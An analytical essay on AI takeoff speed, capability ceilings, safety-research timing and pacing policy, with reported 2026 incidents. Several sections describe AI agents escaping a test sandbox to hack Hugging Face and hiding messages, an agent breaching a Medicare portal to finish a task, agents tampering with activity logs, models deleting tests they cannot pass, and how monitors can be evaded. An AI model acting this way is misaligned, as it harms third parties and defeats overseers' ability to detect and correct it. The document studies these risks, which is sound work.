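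More frequent testing also has a drawback. Anthropic previously required an assessment every three months and found that this pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

Safeguards take longer to build than to review. Suppose a company needs a year to develop and install a system for monitoring its AI. At the old rate of progress, it has to start when its AI is one year of progress below the level at which the existing safeguards fail. If progress is ten times faster, it has to start when its AI is further below that level, by what would have been ten years of progress at the old rate. Few companies would start so early on a problem they could not yet study, and those that did would have to guess what the later systems would be like.

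The ceiling limits how wrong that guess can be. At ten orders of magnitude a year, AI could use up most of Forethought's estimated software headroom while the company was still building its monitoring. If the ceiling were only four orders of magnitude away, AI would reach it in less than five months, and the company could spend the remaining seven adapting its monitoring to a system that had stopped improving. It would still lack adequate monitoring until that work was finished. The company therefore has to decide when to start based on speed, although the ceiling affects how much of its early work will still be useful.

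Anthropic did finish one of the planned safeguards in time. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways round its own bioweapon filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an automated system for this on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule and five weeks before it declared the research threshold met. The work took seven and a half months. At ten times the old pace, AI would have advanced as much in that time as it previously did in more than six years.

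A company can also have a safeguard that doesn't work everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in those protections, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report.

### Whether AI can speed up the safety work

All these calculations assume that AI gets faster while the people checking it don't, but AI that can do AI research can presumably also do safety research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a case in which AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. If AI also made reviews ten times faster, a three-month review would take nine days, and the gap would be no larger than before.

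A commenter in an online discussion estimated how much safety work AI could do. He imagined an AI company whose systems outperform top human experts at AI research, safety research and most other digital work, but are not much more capable than that. Each system works 50 times as fast as a person, and the company can run enough of them to do three million years of human labour every year. It assigns 20% of this labour to safety.

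That is 600,000 years of labour a year, or about 12,000 workers who each do 50 years of work in a calendar year. The commenter rounds this down to 10,000 top experts, who would each do about eight years of work for the company in two months and 25 years in six months. The company would get more in practice, since the AI would also be improving. He concludes that if things still go wrong, either takeoff must be very fast or alignment must be very difficult. He also mentions a third possibility, that alignment research needs far more computing power than the company can spare.

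The calculation depends on the systems already being aligned well enough to try hard on open-ended work that nobody can easily check. The person the commenter was arguing with objected that this assumes much of what safety research has to achieve. The commenter himself estimated a chance of around 40% that systems at this level would secretly work against their developers if companies did nothing specific to prevent it. More labour from such systems could make matters worse. Anthropic acknowledges a similar danger and recommends that developers at this stage consider whether AI has manipulated much of the evidence in their safety assessments.

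Another objection is that some steps in alignment work can't begin until others have finished. Thinking 50 times as fast partly addresses this, because each AI worker can follow a single line of thought for 25 years' worth of effort in six months, but it doesn't shorten the wait for training runs and experiments. Suppose a research programme would take people eight years, including two years of waiting. AI would cut the other six years to about six weeks, but the waiting would still take two years. Work that the commenter fits into two months would then take more than two years.

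AI researchers could shorten the wait by designing smaller experiments or running more of them at once. Capability research involves waiting too, so a shortage of time or chips would slow both capability and safety research. But safety will fall behind if its research has to wait longer, even with equal help from AI. For example, developers might be able to upgrade an existing model every week but need months to find out whether it behaves well over long periods.

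The balance between attack and defence also differs between dangers. Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace with each other in computer security, where both are largely digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make each vaccine dose and give it to someone.

I think the calculation is a good reason to expect a lot of useful safety research during a takeoff of a year or more. It offers little reassurance if takeoff lasts only weeks, or if nobody has yet managed to align the AI.

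### Visibility, steering and preparation

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would be faster than normal policymaking. They group their proposals under three priorities.

Governments first need to see what is happening inside AI companies. Companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, and current reporting rules either don't cover this use properly or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, how staff oversee the AI, and what incidents occur. Governments could also require outside tests before a company uses a new system internally, or station auditors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and large banks. In its proposal for measuring the pace of AI development,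 Anthropic says it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

Some of these reports would help settle disputes about growth models. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists estimating whether labour can replace experiments lack these figures.

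The second priority is the ability to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion. A government could allow companies to continue only if they monitor their automated research adequately. It could also limit how much capabilities increase in a given period, which would directly limit takeoff speed. Chan and colleagues also propose isolated networks for testing systems that might try to escape, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Internationally, they suggest that countries share information about incidents, develop methods for verifying agreements, and make clear whether and how they would deter one another from rapidly expanding automated research.

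The last priority is preparing society for the effects. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They also want better defences against biological attacks, and AI tools that help courts, legislatures and citizens detect unlawful conduct by governments. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so governments would need to start on many of them now.

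Most of these proposals are worth adopting for any ceiling on intelligence well above human level. Reporting rules and emergency plans impose a fairly small burden and would be useful even if progress were slow. Limits on capability growth impose a much larger burden, and the case for them depends more on how fast progress is.

### Slowing down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the United States to support developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked for the ability to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate pause.

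*Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) outlines the debate that followed. Samuel Hammond, an economist who supports pacing, forecasts that AI capabilities could leap forward daily instead of every three to six months. A three-month review would then span about 90 leaps. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, takes pacing to mean a system of permits for training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Replying to an essay by Brendan McCord, he cites bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the Food and Drug Administration that already exercise this kind of authority over private companies.

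Permits of this kind could miss a software intelligence explosion, because a company could make enormous progress without exceeding the limit. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, or set it in effective compute, which is much harder to measure. Tadepalli's proposal to limit computing power for research would work better if experiments matter as much as he thinks.

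Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices developers and governments make, including whether developers hold back a model when something looks wrong. He proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

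Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. The reason Anthropic gives in its scaling policy is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic has also said that one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as preventing misuse by states.

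This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it is much weaker against a joint slowdown or a short pause by a company with a comfortable lead. Anthropic accepts this in its conditional promises. It also has a strong commercial interest in the argument's conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and says it would lose to its rivals without it.

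A coordinated slowdown also faces objections. Faster progress could bring medical cures years or decades sooner, so a delay would harm people those cures would have helped. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to slow AI research, for example by restraining every company except one it favours. A badly designed slowdown could therefore cause the concentration of power that its supporters hope to prevent.

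A joint slowdown requires each participant to trust that the others are complying, and the tools for checking this are not ready. As with any other safeguard, the faster AI progresses, the more it advances while these tools are being developed. If they take two years to develop and progress reaches ten times its old rate, governments that wait for clear proof of an intelligence explosion before starting will get them only after AI has made twenty years' worth of progress at the old rate.

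## Incidents and gradual release: what can be learned between one system and the next

Governments that wait for clear proof of danger, developers who rely on iterative deployment, and people who expect a warning shot to change minds all need evidence of danger to arrive while there is still time to act on it. A weaker system has to show a fault that a stronger one would share. Someone then has to notice the fault, find its cause and fix it before the stronger system arrives.

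Suppose a fault appears two weeks after a company starts using a new system, and staff take four weeks to notice it, six to understand it and six to fix it. The fix is then ready 18 weeks after the system was introduced. If the company introduces a stronger system every 26 weeks, the fix is ready eight weeks before the next one. If it does so every 13 weeks, the stronger system is in use for five weeks before the fix is ready.

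Some fixes have an earlier deadline because a change to how a model learns may have to be ready before training starts, and training can take three months or more. If training takes 13 weeks, even the company that introduces a system every 26 weeks has only 13 weeks to prepare such a change, and would miss the deadline by five weeks. It can still add monitoring or stronger isolation after training.

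Takeoff speed largely determines how much time passes between one system and another that is stronger by a given amount. Any fix for a problem found in the first system has to be finished in that time and also work on the stronger one.

### The case for gradual release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the safest course was to start early and then have a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning in more detail, although its two writers don't fully accept it.

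If progress is slow and has no sudden jumps, each system is only a little stronger than the last, so existing safeguards are less likely to fail all at once. Developers can also use one generation of AI to help align the next, but only if checking alignment research is much easier than doing it and the AI that helps is not dangerous.

The essay argues for starting early because a later takeoff would probably be faster, though it concedes that a late start would give people more time overall if the takeoff were equally slow. A handful of Western companies led the field at the time, and agreeing to slow down would get harder as competitors multiplied. Unused computing power, known as a hardware overhang, could also build up while companies waited. A better algorithm could then run on all of it at once and produce a sudden jump.

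The essay also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments mostly regulate things that already exist. One commenter guessed that if better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better hardware, a six-month pause now takes away about three months during takeoff. The pause is then worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month now. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guessed that access to the powerful systems might make safety research several times more valuable, which would favour not pausing. Both figures are very rough, and the comparison assumes that people would use the later months well.

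Another commenter objected that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff. Developers have some control over when takeoff starts, but its speed depends mostly on the technology. If the technology allows a fast takeoff, starting early just brings it forward.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the overhang argument altogether in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on their book's website. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon led to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, so using all the available hardware wouldn't keep progress gradual. They also point out that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong. Their point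 about thresholds is a stronger objection, because a developer who crossed one would lose the small steps that make gradual release useful.

Gradual release reveals faults that tests miss. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's mood got worse. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. This is a good way to find faults that annoy users, but it would probably miss faults that users liked or never noticed.

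### Which safety research is worth doing

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed changes what people in his field should work on. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. They should treat alignment as an ordinary technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker commercial systems, and companies assign many researchers to them. People who worry about catastrophe should then look ahead for the problems that companies will neglect.

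His examples were two well-known research proposals. In one, developers use existing AI to help people judge the answers of stronger AI. In the other, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can spot the mistakes. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would obviously do simple versions of both, so he saw this research more as a forecast of what industry would do than as a contribution nobody else would make.

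John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that slow takeoff would make many problems appear early, but he expected companies to train their systems to conceal them. If a company rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, it removes the faults that raters can see and may teach the model to hide the others. Customers can't complain about a fault they can't see, so the company has no commercial reason to look for it. On this view, the danger would be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

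Shlegeris replied that people do notice slight misalignment in products they use a lot, such as a Facebook feed optimized for clicks. Wentworth answered that Facebook had a reason to change that feed because users disliked the clickbait. The company is less eager, he argued, to fix a feed that shows people only what they agree with, because it seems fine to each of them. He expected that fixing visible problems would tend to produce subtler ones.

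Both accounts describe real faults. More time between systems helps people fix faults they can already see, but it does little for faults that everyone mistakes for good behaviour, unless researchers use the time to develop better ways to detect them.

Even in a slow takeoff, there are reasons to start safety research before the problems appear. One commenter pointed out that if takeoff lasts N years and the necessary research takes N + 1, the research will be late however large N is. Hiring more people doesn't always help, because arguments need time to mature and spread. The theories of evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be widely accepted, and every organisation able to build dangerous AI would need to accept the results of safety research.

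### Only one critical attempt

The strongest objection to learning step by step is that the most important step happens only once. The first time people run an AI that could defeat them if it tried, everything they know about controlling AI will come from systems that couldn't. If those lessons don't carry over, no one will be able to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky argues that a slower takeoff doesn't remove this problem. He compares it to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow big enough to burn the city down, its keepers have to rely on what they learned when it was small. He imagines two dozen things changing between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. Twelve show early signs, and clever researchers foresee another six. The remaining six come as a surprise, a third of the safeguards fail, and everyone dies.

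A reader replied that safeguards can back each other up. Suppose there are three, each with a one-in-three chance of failing independently of the others. If safety requires all three to work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. But an AI searching for a way past all three would make their failures less independent. If they always fail together, the chance of success drops from 96% to about 67%.

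Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier failures, a claim people often confuse with the first. Car makers learn a lot from crash tests because the cars they sell are almost identical to the ones they crash. A participant in an online exchange thought AI was a harder case because an advanced system could tell whether an opportunity to take over was real, and compared it to a satellite that runs one program in tests and another after launch. Developers could stage fake opportunities, but the participant doubted that these would fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris answered that developers can stage them for weaker systems and improve their alignment methods there.

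His main answer depends on the gap between the level of capability at which AI starts plotting against people and the level at which it could succeed. If plotting starts well below the level needed to succeed, developers can study it while it is still harmless and test ways to prevent it. If it starts well above that level, they will already have very capable AI that isn't plotting and can help with the problem. The critical attempt is most dangerous if the two levels are close together.

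Suppose AI starts plotting two steps above human level and could win at five. Developers would have three years to study the problem if AI advanced one step a year, but less than four months if it advanced ten. Slower progress would give them more time but wouldn't make the lessons more transferable, because the systems they study would be just as far from the dangerous one. If the ceiling were at four steps, AI might plot but could never win. Speed, the ceiling and the gap between plotting and being able to win all matter, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the gap.

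Yudkowsky doubts that the levels would be far enough apart to help, or that companies would use the time between them. When he made the argument, AI models were already cheating on programming tasks by deleting tests they couldn't pass, and nobody had paused development to wait for a fix. Another participant estimated that three years with roughly human-level AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely.

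Yudkowsky is right that if AI becomes capable enough, there will be a first critical attempt at any takeoff speed, but this doesn't show that the attempt will probably fail. Engineers often succeed in conditions they couldn't fully test, and they do better when those conditions are similar to earlier ones. The dragon comparison assumes the new conditions will be very different, which Yudkowsky would have to establish. His doubt about companies is easier to check, because one of them had a serious warning in 2026.

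### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reports METR's finding that 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 unauthorized messages and that over 700 took part in the attack.

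The fault had appeared two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left the first such message during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to clear it, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

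OpenAI had noticed the fault and, in a sense, fixed it without understanding it, but the fix lasted three days. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and three days later an alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

A full explanation took longer. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) listed what outsiders still wanted to know, including how the models had worked together and which internal controls had failed. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released their own 91-page report. Platformer points out that OpenAI gave the two groups access voluntarily and was not required to publish so much detail.

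OpenAI announced its main changes on 18 August. As Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had paused parts of its training for a fortnight, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Its new monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to stop the run. OpenAI expects the new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training.

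This is better than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. A pause also lengthens the interval before the next system, which faster repairs can't do. But OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it had another reason to act. Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework, which committed the company to pausing. So OpenAI already had a model with critical hacking ability at least eight days before it published a full account of what the earlier model had done.

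### The Medicare breach and other cases

On 19 June, Australian time, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

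OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September they emailed the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the message until the next afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) adds that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two days later.

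The agent took no personal information, and the government has since published the data. The incident was close to an ideal warning shot because it did very little damage and showed that an agent given a harmless task would break into a government system to finish it. However, Australia's security agencies had not detected the break-in, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI reviewed its records and reported what it found.

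In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. A day later, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It announced the framework in mid-September. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

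### Comparing the delays with the interval between models

The table counts days from the start of each incident. The last row assumes that OpenAI published its cases from May and June after announcing the framework.

| Incident | Days until the company noticed | Days until the public knew | Days until the company changed its practices | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from the first unauthorised message (12 May) | About 14 (one team), 68 (security alert) | 65 | 98 | Investigation and demands for evidence by US states |
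| Hugging Face, from the break-in (11 July) | 8 | 5 | 38 | As above |
| Medicare portal (19 June) | At most 54 | 97 | 60 (general safeguards) | Planned for 2027, at least 196 days |
| Other published cases (May and June) | At most 168 | 76 to 168 | 76 to 142 (disclosure framework) | Australian law planned for 2027 |

Suppose a new generation of models arrives every three to six months (91 to 183 days). OpenAI changed its safeguards well within 91 days of the break-in, but it missed that mark by a week if we count from the first sign of the fault. The starting date matters because a company that relies on iterative deployment hopes to act on the first sign, before anyone gets hurt.

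If progress were twice as fast, the shorter interval would fall to about 46 days. The response to the break-in would still fit within that time, but OpenAI might not have noticed the Medicare breach until a newer generation was already in use. At ten times the speed, the interval would be nine days, and of OpenAI's own delays, only the eight days between the break-in and the security alert would fit within it.

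Companies can greatly shorten some of these delays. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had similar monitoring at the time, but did not run it on these tests. Detection that took weeks in May could therefore take less than an hour now, at least for behaviour the monitors recognise. Finding the cause and retraining a model will probably still take much longer, because people have to run experiments and check whether the new model behaves differently.

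Changing the law took longer than any company response. On 10 November, 144 days after the Medicare breach, Albanese announced plans for an AI regulator that would enforce standards with financial penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including misaligned behaviour. It was still unclear whether the breach had broken any existing law. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had reported in September that laws starting in 2027 might make such reports mandatory. This is quick for legislation but slower than the six-month interval. A planner who expects a takeoff of a year or two can't count on passing a new law after each warning.

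A reporting rule would shorten the delay between a company noticing a fault and the government learning of it. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach on the day it recorded it, the government would have known about it four weeks earlier. The rule would have little effect on a company that hasn't noticed the fault, so it works best alongside a duty to monitor.

### How a warning can fail in a slow takeoff

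Several years between systems would leave enough time for all these delays, but a warning could still fail if nobody saw the fault. Chan and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, and that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. OpenAI's new monitoring depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Forlini notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

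Wentworth's objection applies to this kind of repair. If a company trains a model against everything its monitors flag, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may misbehave where the monitors don't detect it, and the company can't tell which from the monitors alone. OpenAI also used what it had learned from this incident to improve its monitors, so their success at recognising the same behaviour in old records is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

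People can also see a fault and disagree about its cause. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, whom Muncaster quotes, blamed the people who designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and let it continue after the warning signs. OpenAI's measurements partly support him. With the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise other systems in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, so the model was also at fault. Someone who accepts only Thomas's explanation would improve the safeguards and leave the training unchanged, which might work until a stronger model got round the safeguards.

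An incomplete explanation can do similar damage. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) applies verification and validation, the engineering practice of checking a system against its requirements, to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved on long tasks. Two of OpenAI's written rules covered the behaviour, but it had tested one only in an easy form and the other not at all. Its public explanation didn't trace the failure to the rule the model had broken. One of its remedies was to train the model to remember instructions better. That may well help, but if nobody asks why the tests missed this fault, they can miss the next one in the same way.

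People may also stop worrying after a long series of minor incidents. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Nineteen published cases could mean that OpenAI is finding and correcting faults early, but they could equally be near misses that happened to do little damage. Counting them doesn't settle which, because a company that looks harder will find more. A better test is whether the same kinds of fault recur in later models after the company says it has fixed them.

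Legal rules can add to the problem by counting only incidents that cause harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents filling an abandoned wiki with posts don't clearly fit any incident category in the European rules, because they caused no security incident or measurable damage. Such cases provide warnings with little or no harm. A government that hears only about harmful cases misses these warnings and has to learn from fewer, more damaging incidents.

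A warning may also change the behavior of only the company that receives it. OpenAI's pause delayed OpenAI but not its competitors. Pachocki called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Without them, a company that stops to fix a fault has a commercial reason to keep its next pause short, even if takeoff is slow.

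## Strategic arguments that depend on the ceiling

A pause helps only if the fixes a company makes during it also work on later systems, and how much stronger those systems can become depends on the ceiling. To find out which plans depend on the ceiling, we can hold the speed of progress fixed, change the ceiling by several orders of magnitude, and ask whether a sensible planner would still choose the same plan.

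### Safeguards for the next system or for any system

Suppose a company's monitor blocks harmful plans by its AI, but one harmful plan in a million gets past it. An AI that considers a thousand such plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one that the monitor misses. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is above 99.99%. The company could rely on this monitor if AI could never search many more than a thousand plans. If the ceiling is ten million, the monitor will eventually fail, whether AI takes one year or twenty to reach that ceiling.

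The calculation assumes that the AI can work out in advance which plans will get past the monitor. If it can't, it has to try them, and its first failure would probably raise an alarm. Keeping the monitor secret can therefore offset much of the advantage the AI gets from searching through many plans. But a much more capable AI might reconstruct the monitor from what it knows about the company's methods, so secrecy too works only up to some level of ability.

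If the ceiling is low, the company can keep closing gaps in the monitor until it is good enough for the most capable AI there will ever be. The company eventually needs more than that if the ceiling is high: a safeguard with no gaps for any optimiser (a system that searches for ways to reach a goal) to find, however thoroughly it searches.

A safeguard that checks programs before they run doesn't need to judge every program correctly, which Turing proved impossible. A forum post, *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, points out that a checker can be allowed to answer "don't know". A company could run only the programs that its checker proves harmless, though this would mean rejecting many harmless ones. A cleverer AI would find more programs that pass, but each would still be harmless in the sense that the checker has proved.

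The weak point is the definition of "harmless". The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that even machine-checkable proofs depend heavily on how people state the theorem, and that checking the statement often takes an expert. A program proven never to alter a hospital's records could still email a nurse and ask her to alter them. Nobody can yet define harmlessness precisely enough to prove it of a general AI system, though developers can prove narrower properties, such as that a program never reads a certain part of a computer's memory.

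The ceiling therefore affects how a company should divide its effort. If the ceiling is low, better monitors may be all the company ever needs. If it is high, the company has good reason to restrict what its AI can reach and to start early on methods of proof, even though these may do little for the safety of its next model.

### Encryption and presumed difficulty

Cryptographers routinely design against attackers much stronger than any that exist. The simplest attack is to try every key, and a 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If each guess takes one operation, a gigawatt data centre with 2025 chips would need about a billion years to try them all. With chips at the limit derived from Landauer's principle, it would need about 360 years. The same chips running on the sun's entire output would finish in far less than a second, but they would need 3 × 10^23 years for a 256-bit key.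 A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps to about the square root of the number of keys, which is a good reason to choose the longer key.

Against a brute-force attack, the defender needs only 3.3 more bits of key for each extra order of magnitude of computing. Preparing for a ceiling twelve orders of magnitude away instead of three takes thirty more bits, which adds very little effort, so a planner who has no idea where the ceiling is can assume that it is very high.

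However, an attacker may find a method much better than trying every key. The risk is greatest for public-key encryption, which lets a browser and a website agree on a secret without any prior contact. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret shortcut. Green explains that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, and that too few people have studied them to be sure no good attacks remain. Their difficulty is a conjecture, like the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

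Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. Nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers could restore its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but the loss of efficiency would remove much of its appeal.

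Green finds it particularly concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools that nobody had applied as thoroughly before. The reviewers had therefore not exhausted the known methods, let alone the possible ones. This made two years without a successful attack weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

Claude itself at first relied too much on presumed difficulty. In a second project, on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES, Claude gave up in its first runs on the grounds that the cipher was too well studied. After a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack is still impractical because it works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and requires 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the secret key.

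By December, AI had found weaknesses in encryption that people use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Tangermann (2026) reports in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, so this cryptography had always been easier to break than people believed.

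The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement doesn't name the affected systems or describe the methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. But both companies now plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption by the first half of 2027. They had previously expected this to take several more years.

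The replacements also depend on presumed difficulty. Many use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and on 30 November Anthropic published separate AI-assisted findings about some of them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judges that the new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems. She recommends choosing keys and other settings large enough to withstand AI's improvements in codebreaking. That is sensible and would work against an attack like the one on HAWK, but not against a method that removed the exponential growth in difficulty. Researchers completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for the same standards, in an hour on a laptop, and larger keys would have been little help.

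Mistakes in encryption are also harder to correct than mistakes in monitoring. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports a warning from the NSA that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. A company can replace a flawed monitor, but nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary already has. Encryption that must protect a secret for thirty years has to withstand the best attack anyone finds in that time. Faster progress would bring a successful attack sooner, while a low enough ceiling would prevent one altogether.

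### Encryption that no intelligence can break

Some encryption is secure no matter how much computation an attacker has. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. For a three-letter word, the key might shift each letter by its own random number of places in the alphabet. An eavesdropper who tries all 17,576 possible keys gets every three-letter combination exactly once, including both "yes" and "not", and the intercepted text is no evidence for one over another. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that such a system reveals nothing about the message except its length. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, and it would hold even if the ceiling were a hundred orders of magnitude higher.

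The drawback of one-time pads is that the two sides must exchange a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send, and reusing any of it can expose those messages to an eavesdropper. An AI could also steal the key or deceive the person who holds it. One-time pads therefore suit a few very important secrets better than all internet traffic. A related method splits a password among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, while any two learn nothing about it from their shares. A superintelligence that had won over two of them would still need a third, unless it could get the password another way.

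Ordinary ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share a short key, have no such proof. Green still considers them much harder to break than public-key encryption because their designers deliberately made them messy, and he doubts that more hours of AI effort alone would break them. He also mentions Minicrypt, the theorists' name for a world in which these ciphers are secure but public-key encryption is impossible, so people would have to exchange short keys in advance. That would be very inconvenient for most of the internet, but the operator of a power grid or a weapons system could do it now in case the ceiling on codebreaking is higher than anyone expects.

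### How long chip controls can last

Restrictions on chips rely on dangerous AI needing far more hardware than most people can get. The training run that Forethought assumed for GPT-6 would occupy a gigawatt data centre for 116 days with 2025 chips. Inspectors can easily find a site that uses as much power as a city. But the hardware needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year.

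The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a reduction by a factor of about 2.83 each year. It also gives a figure of 40% a year for improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware. Together, the two trends reduce the energy needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about four each year (2.83 × 1.4).

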